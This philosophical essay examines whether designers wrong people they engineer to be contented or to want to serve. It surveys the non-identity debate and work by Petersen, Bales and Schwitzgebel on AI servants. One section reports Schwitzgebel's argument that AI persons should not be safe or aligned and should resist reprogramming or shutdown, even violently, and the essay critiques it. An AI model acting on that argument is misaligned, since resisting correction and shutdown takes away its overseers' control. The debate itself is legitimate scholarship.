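Suppose a rich stranger drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. Seana Shiffrin thinks he has harmed you and is accountable for it, even though the gold leaves you better off overall. She allows that we may harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious woman's arm to pull her out of a wreck. But she thinks we may not do so merely to confer a benefit, for example by breaking the woman's arm to give her a gold bar.

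Shiffrin applies this to having children. Every life brings burdens, including illness, grief and the knowledge of death. Parents impose these burdens without the child's consent, and doing so doesn't save the child from anything worse, since a child who never exists is in no danger. Shiffrin thinks having children always needs justifying, though she doesn't conclude that it is always wrong. She also thinks parents may owe their children something for creating them, even when the children's lives are good.

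On Shiffrin's account, a harmed person has to endure a life or circumstances that conflict with her will. *Persons in Prospect*, where Velleman discusses Shiffrin's paper at length, explains this in terms of passivity, so that something is bad enough to count as harm because we undergo it unwillingly.

On Shiffrin's account, the designers of a perfectly contented population would have wronged its members less than our parents wronged us. A settler undergoes almost nothing unwillingly. She likes her work and her room, and if the prospect of dying at eighty troubled her, better founders could have given her a calmer attitude to death. Each such improvement would leave her with less to endure, so the founders would have less to justify.

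A critic might reply that the founders imposed the will by which the settler judges everything else, which is much more than a burden. But the rest of us didn't consent to our first wants either. And an unrequested gift doesn't wrong anyone if it comes with no burden. If the stranger had quietly paid the value of the gold into your bank account, you would have little to complain about. To call the settlers' wants a burden when nobody minds having them, the critic has to claim that it is good for a person to have wants of her own making, and Shiffrin's account of harm doesn't include that claim.

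### What creators owe the people they create

Velleman admires Shiffrin's argument but thinks that acts before a person's birth can neither harm nor benefit her. In *Persons in Prospect*, he bases parents' obligations on the predicament that a child is born into. Unlike a cat, which is born equipped for the activities that make up a good life for it, a child has to acquire the abilities she needs and work out what sort of person to be and what to do with herself. She will flourish if she succeeds and suffer if she fails, and she can't do any of it without years of help. Parents owe her that help because they put her in this position, just as someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool has a stronger duty to jump in than bystanders do.

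The founders could answer that they have been model parents by this standard, because they made life very easy for the settlers. A settler doesn't have to work out what to do with herself. Her wants suit her circumstances from the start, much as a cat's do, and the founders provide everything she needs to satisfy them.

Velleman's second requirement is a better basis for criticism. He holds that people who create human life must show due consideration for its importance, much as someone who makes a work of art ought to make it well if she makes it at all. He thinks we should create the lives in which personhood is most likely to flourish and avoid creating lives that are truncated from the start. If the founders design a person so that she never has to develop an identity of her own, her life might well count as truncated. Her happiness does not answer this criticism, because the founders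 have slighted the value of personhood in her, not her well-being.

Someone could be wronged in this way without any loss to her interests, odd as that may seem. Velleman gives the example of officials who dispense with expensive public safety measures. The person who dies as a result may have been near the end of a terminal illness and so have lost very little. The officials never had him in mind, just as the founders never had any particular settler in mind. They still wronged him, because they disregarded the value of human life and his turned out to be the life at stake.

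This is the most promising account for someone who objects to engineered contentment in itself, since it condemns kind founders as well as greedy ones. But it would also put many ordinary parents in the wrong, because Velleman thinks that we must have the children to whom we can give the best start. He also argues that anonymous sperm donation wrongs the resulting children, because a life cut off from its ancestry is truncated. He admits that he can't derive this from moral principles and relies instead on the near-universal human practice of raising children among their kin. People have no comparable experience with designed populations, so a critic of the founders would have to work out without such evidence what a full life for a designed person includes.

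Velleman's account also leaves the founders a way to avoid wronging anyone, because the obligations it describes are owed only to persons. If the founders removed so many capacities that the settlers could no longer ask what to do with themselves, they might have made something closer to a very clever cat, and nobody thinks a cat is owed a chance to decide who to be. It would be strange if the founders could avoid wronging anyone by taking away nearly all of the settlers' independence instead of a little.

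Smolkin and Velleman can say that the founders wronged the settlers even if the settlers feel no burden and make no complaint, because both rely on an objective good, autonomy for Smolkin and the flowering of personhood for Velleman. Harman can agree only if she counts some states as bad even when nobody minds them. Shiffrin's objection, by contrast, can be avoided by creating people who don't mind their condition. So a subjectivist can reject premise 4, agree that the ticket agent wronged Smith, and still conclude that the founders wronged nobody. Showing that the founders wronged the settlers requires a view about what makes a life good, in addition to the counterexamples to premise 4.

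### Waiving the complaint

Suppose that the settlers do have a right to a more independent start in life. Parfit argued that people who are glad to exist, like the man who wrote to *The Times*, would waive such a right. When an unconscious patient needs immediate heart surgery, we don't accuse the surgeon of violating her right against bodily injury. We presume that she would waive it, because insisting on it would do her no good. Likewise, the man would not have benefited if his mother had respected his right to a better start, since he would not have been born. If we can foresee that a person will never want a right enforced, violating it may be only a technicality.

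One of several answers in *Persons in Prospect* is that people can be glad to exist without excusing their parents. A woman who had a son at fourteen can love him and be thankful for him, and still think she should not have had a child at that age. Her son can think the same. Velleman thinks the son can reasonably blame her while being glad he was born, and expects him to do so once he notices that other children took for granted the best start their parents could give.

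This fairly describes many people's feelings about their parents, but it will not help the settlers. A settler who visits a city and sees how other people live will be pleased to get home. If the founders were thorough, she will approve of her own existence and, in general, of creating people like her.

Velleman also questions whether the waiver would be valid, which matters more here. A tenant with a right to heating might sensibly insist on it as long as she has some prospect of getting the heating fixed. If the landlord then sells the boiler and makes clear that he won't replace it, she can either give up her right or keep it for the sake of complaining, and she may well think complaining petty. Nobody would say that the landlord had thereby earned a release. The child of a fourteen-year-old differs from the tenant because he never had any prospect of a better start. But his choice is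 equally narrow, and Velleman concludes that a waiver given under these conditions is less than fully voluntary.

The settler's choice is narrower still. Her right was never going to be fulfilled, and the founders also took away any wish to protest. This matters because we presume the surgeon's patient consents based on what we know about her wishes before she lost consciousness. If the surgeon had hypnotized her on the way to the hospital so that she would approve of whatever he did, her approval would not be evidence of what she wanted, and he could not use it to justify his actions.

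The founders can reply that all parents shape their children's attitudes, and many teach them to be grateful and slow to blame. When a daughter raised this way forgives her parents, we still treat her forgiveness as valid, even though they taught her to be forgiving. It is also valid if we could have predicted it, just as a debt is canceled even when the lender is so generous that he always cancels debts.

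But the generous man's debtors didn't make him generous. Suppose a debtor had slipped him a drug that left him unable to care about money. We would think he was still owed the debt. The founders are like that debtor, because the waiver excuses them and they arranged for it in advance. Unlike the settler, the drugged man had a will of his own beforehand. It seems more natural to think this difference leaves the settler with no point of view independent of the founders from which to give a waiver, though some people will think it restores the waiver's authority.

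Disregarding the settlers' waiver doesn't establish that they had a right to waive. If subjectivism is true, they probably had none. A settler's attitude may properly decide other matters. If the founders apologized to her when she was fifty and offered compensation, she would be entitled to send them away. But forgiving someone presupposes that he did something wrong, so her willingness to let the matter drop could not show that the founders were innocent when they created her.

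### Foreseen gladness

The founders might drop the language of rights and argue that it is all right to create the settlers because they will be glad to have been created. Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of argument in a 2009 paper on what she calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Such reasoning is often sensible. If you are deciding whether to go to a movie or stay in and work on a paper, it helps to notice that tomorrow you will be glad if you worked and sorry if you didn't.

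In other cases, expecting to be glad about a choice doesn't settle whether to make it. A teenager who is thinking of having a baby can be sure that she will love it and be glad she had it. The parents of a deaf baby, deciding whether to have his deafness cured, can foresee that if they don't, they will love him as a deaf adult and be glad they left him alone. Harman's explanation is that we become attached to the people in our lives and to the lives we actually have. These attachments can make it reasonable to prefer what happened to something that would have been better, so being glad because of them doesn't show that we chose well.

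If you work on a paper tonight instead of watching a movie, you will be glad tomorrow because you will see that the paper matters, which is already a reason to work tonight. The teenager's gladness comes from a love for her child that doesn't exist yet and wouldn't exist if she waited. Velleman similarly says that a mother can't choose to create the very child she will later love, only to create some child or other.

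The settlers' gladness is weaker evidence than the teenager's. Her love for her baby will develop in response to the baby, while the founders could have specified the settlers' gladness before deciding anything else about their lives. Because of the self-endorsement circle described earlier, the settlers would have been glad under any design the founders chose. Velleman worries that even an ordinary disadvantaged child's natural attachment to himself may, in effect, force him to be thankful for his existence, and he is inclined to call it cruel to bring people into lives like that. The settlers' gratitude is forced more literally, because the founders designed it. But a disadvantaged child may resent having to be thankful, and a settler will not, so anyone who thinks the cruelty lies in that resentment will find no cruelty in the settlement.

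Harman's argument defeats a justification, but it doesn't show whether the founders needed one. We ask the teenager for a justification because we already think her child will have a hard time, whereas a subjectivist doesn't think the settlers will.

### Accepting that nobody is wronged

David Heyd and David Boonin accept that the choices in non-identity cases are not wrong. Heyd excuses even the creators of miserable people, and he sometimes seems to excuse creators who could have given the same person a better life, provided that it was also up to them whether she existed. On that version of his view, the founders are blameless even if premise 1 is false. Heyd places such choices outside ordinary morality, as neither permissible nor wrong, but insists that we may still wrong others by them. For example, someone who buries broken glass in the woods before conceiving a child may not have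 wronged her own child, but she has wronged the neighbors' children, who will also cut their feet on it.

Boonin defends a more moderate view, which doesn't cover lives that are worse than no life at all. He also explains why he thinks the rest of us get these cases wrong. Nearly all the badly off people we have come across were made worse off by something. In non-identity cases, people are badly off without having been made worse off, but according to Boonin, we find this hard to keep in mind, so we react to the slave child or the depleted generations as we would to ordinary victims. Once we see the mistake, he thinks, we should be more comfortable concluding that nobody has wronged them.

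This explanation is more convincing for the settlers than for the cases Boonin had in mind. Most people we know of who are satisfied with very little had their hopes crushed by somebody, such as the wife in the miserable marriage or the Deltas after their electric shocks. So when we hear that a million people want only a small room and plain food, we naturally look for whoever crushed their hopes, but in the settlers' case nobody did.

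A defender of the founders can share Kavka's outrage at the slave child case without giving up Boonin's view. Once the child is born, other people can make him worse off. The couple hand over a baby who would be better off if they kept him. Even if the contract leaves them unable to keep him, the master could free him on any day of his life and doesn't. These are ordinary wrongs against an existing person, and the couple are accomplices because they set out to make them happen. The founders do nothing like this to the settlers, since after creating them they only give them what they want.

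Boonin's view doesn't require us to admire the people who made the settlers. We can think them mean or arrogant and wish they had made other people instead, as long as we give up the claim that they wronged somebody. David Wasserman remarks that a person's difficulties may be acceptable if he couldn't otherwise have had his life. Even that would be too gloomy a description of a settler's life, since she doesn't notice any difficulties.

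The main objection to Boonin's explanation is that it doesn't match our experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that readers of Parfit have the relevant distinction clearly in mind and still think it wrong to deplete the world's resources. If that judgment came from a confusion, it should have faded once the confusion was explained. It also seems incredible that we should escape blame for what we do to future people whenever our conduct happens to affect when they are conceived.

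The objection has considerable force against Boonin's view of Depletion, where later people can tell us what they lack. Its force in the founders' case depends on whether our disapproval is as hard to give up there. We can test this by changing one detail. Suppose the founders could not have created people with ordinary wants, and had to choose between a million contented settlers and an empty island. Bales found that he still held his judgment about the slave child after a similar change. Someone who follows Smolkin or Velleman may have to say that the founders should have left the island empty. Others will find that they no longer disapprove, which means they objected only to the choice of this population over a better one, not to a wrong against the settlers.

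## The dispute over creating people who want to serve

The settlers want very little, whereas willing servants gladly live for the sake of others. Philosophers have argued about willing servants since about 2006, in the only sustained debate about designed contentment. They usually imagine intelligent machines and assume that these would be persons, meaning beings whose lives matter as much as ours, human or not. Most also grant that the servants would be glad to exist, so they rarely dispute premise 2, that the lives are worth living. They argue instead about whether a designer can wrong someone who loves her life and could not have had another.

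### Petersen's defense

Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argued that it is permissible to create people who want, by design, to do jobs the rest of us dislike. He distinguishes this from slavery, which he thinks requires forcing someone to work against her will. He also condemns changing the wants of a person who already exists, but his robots would want to serve from the start.

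Petersen likens engineered servants to Labradors. Breeders made retrievers love fetching because it was useful to hunters, but he argues that we don't wrong a retriever by throwing it a stick, and that stopping it from fetching would be less kind. If we made the dog much more intelligent but left its desires alone, it would fetch more resourcefully, and he sees no reason to think that fetching would become bad for it. If we imagine the clever dog as bored, he thinks we are imagining ourselves in its place. Many philosophers of mind regard intelligence as something like skill in adapting to reach one's goals, whatever those goals are. On that view, an intelligent robot could enjoy clean laundry as much as we enjoy sex. Petersen points out that human desires can seem arbitrary too, since we go to some trouble to drink tea.

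Eric Schwitzgebel, one of Petersen's critics, reports in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) that Petersen also likens a designed servant to a human dishwasher. A man might think it over, find that he doesn't mind washing dishes all day, and take the job because it pays for the modest life he wants. Nobody would call him a slave, the argument goes, so it is hard to see why we should object to a machine that we have designed to reach the same conclusion.

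In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build any kind of person, of flesh or metal, at the push of a button. The first button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's genes. Others make people who are immune to the lure of tobacco or who love mathematics, then people who like nothing better than making others happy, and finally people who delight in doing your laundry. Petersen can't find a principled place to stop. He thinks natural selection might someday produce humans who live to help others, and that it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. If the Person-o-Matic built an exact copy of such a person, he would find it very odd to call the copy less free than the original. He adds that a desire to do laundry should leave a person as free as an equally strong desire to sculpt.

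Petersen's servants can also change their minds. Just as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating, a robot might reason itself out of doing laundry, and Petersen thinks it would then be wrong to make it continue. If everyone gave up wearing clothes, he thinks, we would have to find dirty laundry for a robot that still wanted to wash it. He rules out creating people who want to kill, whose lives would be miserable, or who crave tasks that endanger them.

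The row-of-buttons example is persuasive if we judge each design only by the person it produces. But someone who thinks the designer's reason for pushing the button matters can say that the copy and the original differ, even if no examination could tell them apart.

### Walker's happy slave

Mark Walker (2006) imagined a nanny robot, the Mary Poppins 3000, that arrives from the factory begging to look after its buyer's children. He argued that its makers would have created a happy slave, robbing it of "the ability to decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing" (quoted in Petersen).

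In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) replies to Walker while discussing robots designed for sex. He agrees that owning such a robot would be slavery and thinks the law should forbid it. But he argues that people could pay for a robot's creation without owning the robot, as parents pay for hospital delivery rooms without owning their babies. If we then let the robot do whatever we let adult humans do, Petersen can't see which freedom it would lack. It will probably choose the life it craves, but he thinks humans also follow their cravings when they eat.

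Petersen also suggests that the robot might owe its manufacturer the cost of making it plus a reasonable profit, and could escape the debt through bankruptcy. This seems less innocent than the delivery room example. A company that chooses what someone will enjoy doing, then bills her for being made that way, could keep her working for years without threatening her. Petersen notes that indentured servitude can shade into ownership.

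Petersen then asks whom the designer has wronged. If we had pushed the button for a sculptor instead of a launderer, we would have created someone else, so the launderer has lost nothing. But he doesn't rely on premise 4. He allows that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being overall than an alternative, even if it is worse for nobody. So he accepts that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor if the sculptor's life would be better. But he thinks a manufacturer would usually be choosing between making a launderer and making nobody, and that it is permissible to add a worthwhile life even when better lives are possible. Otherwise, he argues, we should try to prevent the birth of dolphins, and hardly any human would be permitted to have children.

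Walker thought it somewhat desperate to defend creating servants on the grounds that they would rather exist than not. Someone choosing between one punch in the face and two, Walker argued, would first ask whether she could avoid being punched at all. Petersen replies that if the servant's life is worth living, it is more like a kiss than a punch, and that it would be foolish to refuse one kiss because you or somebody else might have had two.

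The kiss is the better comparison if the life is a good one, but it doesn't help the settlement's founders. They had a million places to fill and could have created people with ordinary wants, so by Petersen's reasoning they probably acted wrongly if those people would have had better lives. But Petersen doubts that people who like simple things have poorer lives. John Stuart Mill distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones by asking which people prefer once they have experienced both, and Petersen points out that a launderer who had tried both might well prefer laundry to Shakespeare.

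### Bales's stipulated servant

Maciej Musiał (2017) objected that designed servants would have an unequal relationship with their makers, which would hinder them from forming an independent identity. On Bales's reading, Musiał holds that intentionally choosing a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Bales and Petersen both find this too strong, arguing that if a god designed us, we are no less free or valuable. Bales suspects that creators can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if they have its flourishing in mind and leave it plenty of room to decide how to flourish.

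Bales thinks the wrong lies in creating someone specifically to be a servant. To isolate that wrong, he describes a servant that gives critics as little else as possible to object to. It is about as intelligent as a human being, serving makes it happy, and it has no unrelated desires. It has wanted to serve since it came into existence, never has to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. Objections to ownership and force don't apply, because nobody needs to own or force it. Bales argues that its creators would still impair its autonomy, meaning, broadly, that it would not govern itself in the appropriate way. He leaves open whether it would have less autonomy than it would have had otherwise or simply lack it. If premise 1 is true, a complaint on the servant's own behalf can only be that it lacks autonomy.

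Bales's servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants dinner. Everything it wants derives from what somebody else wants, and Bales doubts that anyone governs herself if she has to consult another person's wishes every time she acts. He compares the servant with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The wife still has some wants of her own. Bales thinks the servant's independence of mind is more deeply impaired because it has none, even though this might seem to make it better off, since serving can't frustrate wants it doesn't have.

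Bales says explicitly that this argument doesn't apply to Petersen's launderer, who wants clean laundry, not a satisfied owner. For such cases he objects to how the servant came to have its desires. In his view, a person's autonomy is impaired if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, whatever those desires are. That objection would also count against the founders, who chose the settlers' tastes to save money.

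Bales therefore has to maintain, against Petersen, that two people with the same mind can differ in autonomy. He uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is a relaxed one who is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotizes Beth into having a mind like Ann's. Ann still seems autonomous, and Beth does not. But the dean took Beth's way of life from her, and Petersen condemns that as readily as Bales does. A closer test would be a third student, whom the dean builds from nothing with a mind just like Ann's. It is much less obvious that she is less autonomous than Ann. Bales would presumably think the dean's purpose in making her matters, and Petersen would not.

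### Telling hypnosis from upbringing

Outside influences shape everyone's desires, so Bales needs to explain why hypnosis impairs autonomy and ordinary parenting usually doesn't. He considers two explanations, both of which imply that creating his servant is wrong.

Mele's account distinguishes causing someone to have a desire from compelling her to have it. As Bales interprets it, creators compel a being if they give it desires that it can't in practice shed. Humans may have a few of these, such as the desires for food and warmth, but we also have many that we can shed and many that we develop ourselves. Bales's servant wants only to serve, and has no contrary desire that might lead it to change. On this account, it would also be wrong to create someone with only an unsheddable love of sculpture. But we may create people who like to serve if they have enough other wants that they could revise.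 Petersen's launderer might qualify, since it can reason its way out of wanting to do laundry, although he says this could be about as unlikely as our giving up food and sex. The account counts against creating the settlers, because the founders gave them no wish for change.

On Bales's preferred account, an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for her as an agent. Only agents can fail to show respect, so the laws of physics and natural selection don't threaten our autonomy. This lets him answer founders who say that nobody chooses her own first wants. Designers show disrespect when they direct a person's agency toward their own wishes, as if she were a tool. They also show it by making someone who won't respect herself, since Bales thinks that a person who acts only on another's wishes fails to respond properly to her own value. But a settler wants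 a small room for herself, not to please the founders, so this account counts more clearly against creating a willing servant than against creating a settler.

Bales can also explain why we needn't feel guilty about Labradors. They have many desires that have nothing to do with us, and they often want to keep playing fetch after we want to stop. Dogs also have a simpler kind of agency, so respecting it may require less. He declines to discuss a Labrador with human intelligence because he would rather not extend his judgment to an imaginary species.

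Bales answers the non-identity argument by rejecting premise 4, citing broken promises, lies and the husband who changes his wife's restaurant order. He adds that such acts can be wrong even if they benefit someone and increase total well-being. This matters because Petersen had already replaced premise 4 with a concern for overall well-being.

But the servant, like the settlers, had made no decision that its designers could override. To show that the designers wronged the servant, Bales relies on Kavka's slave child example and on Smolkin's view that autonomy is a central good. The servant therefore has a complaint only if autonomy is good for a being that has no interest in it. Bales worries that he may be anthropomorphizing, because autonomy might matter only to creatures with a psychology like ours. But he doubts this, because he thinks agency of a certain kind deserves respect wherever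 it occurs.

### Klara and the cow

Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) argued that if an AI system deserves the moral consideration we give humans, its designers should make it appreciate its own value and moral status. They called this the Self-Respect Design Policy. According to Bales, they were mainly thinking of servants that would give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human desire. He points out that most servants needn't be like that, so this defense of the policy doesn't show that willing servitude is wrong in general.

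Schwitzgebel tries to close this gap in his 2025 paper, which his website lists as a draft. He discusses Klara, the robot who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is designed to be a child's companion, and she would gladly die to make the life of her child, Josie, even modestly better. At the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, serenely remembering her years of service. She has made several people happier and nobody unhappy, and Schwitzgebel admits that the world seems better with her in it. He still calls her creation an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see that she matters as much as Josie but not the feelings to match.

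A more extreme example comes from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which a large cow-like animal comes to the table, recommends parts of its body and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Petersen says that creating this animal would probably be impermissible "on various grounds", but he doesn't name them. He can't easily appeal to what the animal loses by dying, because it wouldn't otherwise have existed and may have been quite happy until it died.

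Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the animal doesn't see that its life is worth more than somebody's meal. In one of his three arguments that self-respect is good in itself, he imagines the animal recognizing its own worth but otherwise unchanged, ignoring any distress this might cause when the restaurant kills it. He finds the result better than the original, and he finds that something important is lost if we make the opposite change to a being that respects itself. He concedes that this argument has no force for readers who don't share the intuition.

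He also argues from our attitudes to other people. We think a person should recognize everyone else's worth, and it would be odd for her to make an exception of herself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then notice that one of them is you. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone doesn't deserve your respect. This is a good argument against a servant who believes that she matters less than others. But Klara could believe that she matters as much as Josie and still prefer to devote her life to Josie, as some saintly people devote theirs to strangers. To find fault with her, we have to say how much weight a person must give her own interests, and Schwitzgebel admits that he can't say exactly where sacrifice becomes a failure of self-respect.

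Finally, Schwitzgebel points out that most of the main ethical traditions already value self-respect, including Kantianism and the major monotheistic religions, and that Aristotle counted proper pride as a virtue. Classical utilitarians are the exception, and Schwitzgebel says he will probably just have to disagree with them. Petersen is a utilitarian, so although agreement among the other traditions may reassure people who belong to them, it gives him no reason to change his mind.

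### The man who cleans the cafeteria

To answer the dishwasher comparison, Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam has never looked for a more prestigious job. He likes brief intellectual conversations with professors, reads in the evenings, and rides his motorcycle through the desert on weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in this, because the job serves Cam's interests. Cam would leave if the conditions became bad enough, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. Similarly, it is probably admirable for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade to save a child, but it would be a mistake for him to die to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death, as Klara gladly would.

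Schwitzgebel says he would accept a robot that chose Cam's life for Cam's reasons, but that position allows a good deal of designed contentment. Petersen's launderer also works for its own satisfaction. It could refuse to be overworked and insist on its turn with the library books while wanting little except clean shirts. The settlers also resemble Cam in their modest tastes, simple work and small pleasures. If founders gave them a firm sense of their rights, they would seem to have as much self-respect as he does.

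Schwitzgebel and Garza's earlier work still offers a way to object to the settlement. Cam had a long childhood in which he could try out values and reject the ones his parents preferred, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think intelligent machines should have a similar period before they commit themselves to washing dishes. The founders could give the settlers a long childhood too, but it would mean little if they had already fixed the outcome. Schwitzgebel thinks reconsidering the values your makers tried to give you is part of being an autonomous person. This objection applies to the settlers because of their lack of openness to other values, not because they are satisfied with small rooms.

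Schwitzgebel addresses the non-identity problem without assuming that it is good to create happy lives. He imagines parents who have a child only on condition that they will kill the child painlessly at nine, so they can spend their money on something else. The child is happy and would probably rather exist than not. In Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, people similarly raise children to harvest their organs when they are young adults. Schwitzgebel expects us to condemn both practices, and concludes that creating happy slaves is also wrong, though perhaps less so.

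Most readers will agree about the children. But both cases include a killing, which is an ordinary wrong against someone who already exists, like the enslavement of Kavka's child. Nobody needs to wrong a willing servant in this way after creating it.

### Self-respect and AI safety

Schwitzgebel's view conflicts with a major aim of AI research. He calls an AI system safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match ours. People who work on AI safety want systems to be both because they fear, as Schwitzgebel does, that a very intelligent system with other goals might outwit us and even wipe us out.

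He also sees why designers might want to build machines like Klara. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious or deserves rights, and he doesn't expect an answer within twenty years. Designers might think they needn't find out with a machine like Klara, because they can use her as they like if she has no moral standing, and are giving her what she wants if she does.

Schwitzgebel rejects this solution. He argues that safe and aligned systems can't reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression, and that any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both. He concludes that no such system should be safe and aligned. Klara might be able to rebel but would never do it, so he adds a version of the argument that also requires an inclination to rebel. If we treated such beings badly enough, he thinks, they should be ready to resist being reprogrammed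 or shut down, even violently.

As Schwitzgebel says, the argument depends on fairly strong definitions of safety and alignment. Decent human neighbors aren't safe in his sense, because they would defend themselves if we attacked them, but we live beside them without much fear. Someone could therefore aim to build AI persons that are only as safe as decent neighbors. But a neighbor can't outwit all of humanity, and we have long experience of judging what other humans will do. Even someone who accepts everything Schwitzgebel says about self-respect has reason to worry that a far more capable being could mistakenly decide we were oppressing it, and that we might not survive its mistake.

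His main advice is not to create such beings. People who want safe and aligned AI can have it if they leave out whatever would give it humanlike moral standing, such as consciousness, if that is what matters. He and Garza also recommend against building systems whose standing is debatable, because we would risk either sacrificing real human interests for a thing that has none or gravely wronging a person. Combining the policies, he concludes that we shouldn't make a system safe and aligned unless we know that it doesn't have humanlike standing. He makes an exception if all of humanity were in danger and only a safe, aligned, humanlike superintelligence could save it, but he doesn't say how certain we would have to be. Developers who believe that humanity needs their project to avoid disaster may decide too easily that the exception covers them.

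The advice will be hard to follow if nobody can know what it requires us to know. Bales also recommends making AI systems that either lack moral status or aren't willing servants, but he sees difficulties with both options. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be hard to achieve and might not be desirable. We also want AI to help people and not hurt them, and an obvious way to achieve this is to make it want only what we want. Petersen, who thinks that creating willing servants is permissible, is also cautious. He writes that if he is wrong, we risk creating a new race of slaves, which would be far worse than missing out on some happy servants. He also warned in 2007 that once people could build such robots, they would have a strong incentive to find arguments for doing so.

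### Kind and humble designers

Bartek Chomanski (2019) argues that the wrong lies in the designer's character. He concedes that the servants might be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy, and that creating them might do more good than harm. But he thinks their makers inevitably show something like the vice of manipulativeness. In a later paper, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…*, he argues that this isn't a sufficient reason to criminalize the practice.

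Petersen had already complained that calling a design vicious does little to explain why it is bad, since we would still want to know why it is vicious. Clare Palmer had the same doubt about the blind hens. When Paul Thompson suggested that the fault might lie in the breeders' character, she wrote that it was "hard to get a grip on" why we should think so.

In *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, Murphy and Kabasenche (2018) answer Palmer by examining motives. They accept her argument that disenhanced animals aren't worse off. But they say a breeder who wants to improve animals' lives only when production doesn't fall doesn't have a purely altruistic motive. They ask for reasonable consistency rather than purity, and point out that the farming industry could already do much more for its animals. They also recall the lobotomies that surgeons performed on about 60,000 Americans between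 1936 and 1956, supposedly to relieve suffering. Women received 60% of them, although state hospitals held more men, and psychiatrists thought women could return to domestic life more easily afterward than men could return to careers.

We can therefore test a company's claim that it makes willing servants for their own good by asking whether it lets them leave and whether it still looks after them when they no longer make money. Many companies would probably fail. But a designer with good motives could pass, and Murphy and Kabasenche grant that if breeders acted from a primarily good motive, we would have reason to think the act was good.

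The charge of bad character fails against a kind designer of servants, as Kavka's rule failed against the kindly founder, because nothing is wrong with her motives. She might also be humble, asking others for advice and helping any servant that changed its mind. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (Musiał 2024), which takes up Chomanski's argument, also discusses cases in which designers avoid the vice.

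Another of Murphy and Kabasenche's points applies even to the kind designer. They think that a caring person responds to another's needs instead of imposing her own, and that breeders who reduce an animal's capacities remove its needs without responding to them. The kind designer can't respond to needs that her servants have independently of her, because she decided what they would need. Humility also gives her a reason to hesitate, since a humble person should doubt that she knows the best way to live and so should make people who can disagree with her. Perhaps a humble designer wouldn't make Bales's servant.

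This improves on calling the designer manipulative, but it relies on the view that people ought to have minds of their own. A humble designer who doesn't hold that view might notice that people with independent minds are often miserable and decide that she shouldn't gamble with someone else's happiness. To say that she has gone wrong, we need something like the claims Bales and Schwitzgebel make about autonomy and self-respect. Bales's talk of disrespect raises the same issue. The kind designer has no contempt for her servants, so she is disrespectful only in the sense that she made people who won't value their own agency as they should.

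In *We should not make human-like AI* (2026), Alexander Pruss argues that we make artifacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if our purpose is for that person to live a free life of their own, because we have no right to impose any purpose on a person's life. He adds that anyone who designs a digital person decides its basic purposes, and that nobody has a right to that kind of control over another person.

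Parents who have a child so that she can live a free life also have a purpose for her, and we don't usually blame them. Pruss can answer that parents don't choose their child's basic desires, but then his objection is to control, which isn't limited to creating servants or contented people. A designer who gave her creations ordinary curiosity, or the self-respect that Schwitzgebel recommends, would also be choosing their basic attitudes. On Pruss's view, she would have no more right to do so than Klara's makers had.

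## Comparing whole populations when no one is worse off

Someone who thinks the founders wronged nobody may still think the world would have been better with different people in it. Premise 4 rules out this judgment, but an impersonal principle can rank one population below another even if they have no members in common. To use such a principle against the founders, a critic has to say how good the settlers' lives are. If the two designs would produce different numbers of people, the critic also has to say how to weigh the number of lives against their quality.

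### Populations of the same size

Parfit suggested the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, for choices between outcomes in which the same number of people would ever live. According to Q, it would be worse if the people who live "are worse off, or have a lower quality of life" than the people who would have lived instead. Q applies whether or not anybody would exist in both outcomes, so it implies that it would be better if Clare waited.

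If Q is true, premise 4 is false as a claim about outcomes. Q applies to the settlement because the founders could have created a million people with ordinary wants instead of the million settlers. As with the wide principle, whether Q counts against the settlement depends on the measure of well-being. Let zero again stand for a life barely worth living. If an objective measure gives each ordinary person 7 and each settler 2, Q implies that the founders chose the worse outcome. If a subjective measure gives everybody 8, Q doesn't imply this. A subjectivist can therefore accept Q and give up premise 4 without objecting to the settlement.

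Q also covers only populations of equal size, as Parfit knew. He hoped to find a wider principle, Theory X, that would justify Q and also cover populations of different sizes. In *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem*, Lillehammer doubts that Q is much use without such a principle, because reproductive choices can change how many children are born. Couples who use in vitro fertilization may have twins, and some couples would stop at one child if that child were severely disabled but have several if the child were healthy. He also suspects that it is ad hoc to confine a principle to equal numbers.

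Parfit (2004), in *Postscript*, was a little more hopeful. He thought philosophers might "quarantine" their difficulties within choices that affect how many people exist. If so, we can trust Q when comparing a million settlers with a million ordinary people, even if no theory deals well with populations of different sizes. But the founders chose contented people because they are cheap, and a designer with a fixed budget can make more of them, so the choice may also affect how many people exist.

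### One budget, two populations

Suppose the founders have 1,000 units of resources, enough to support either 100 ordinary people, who need ten units each, or 1,000 engineered people, who need one each. Everyone in both populations scores 8 on a subjective measure of well-being, but on an objective measure each ordinary person scores 7 and each engineered person 2.

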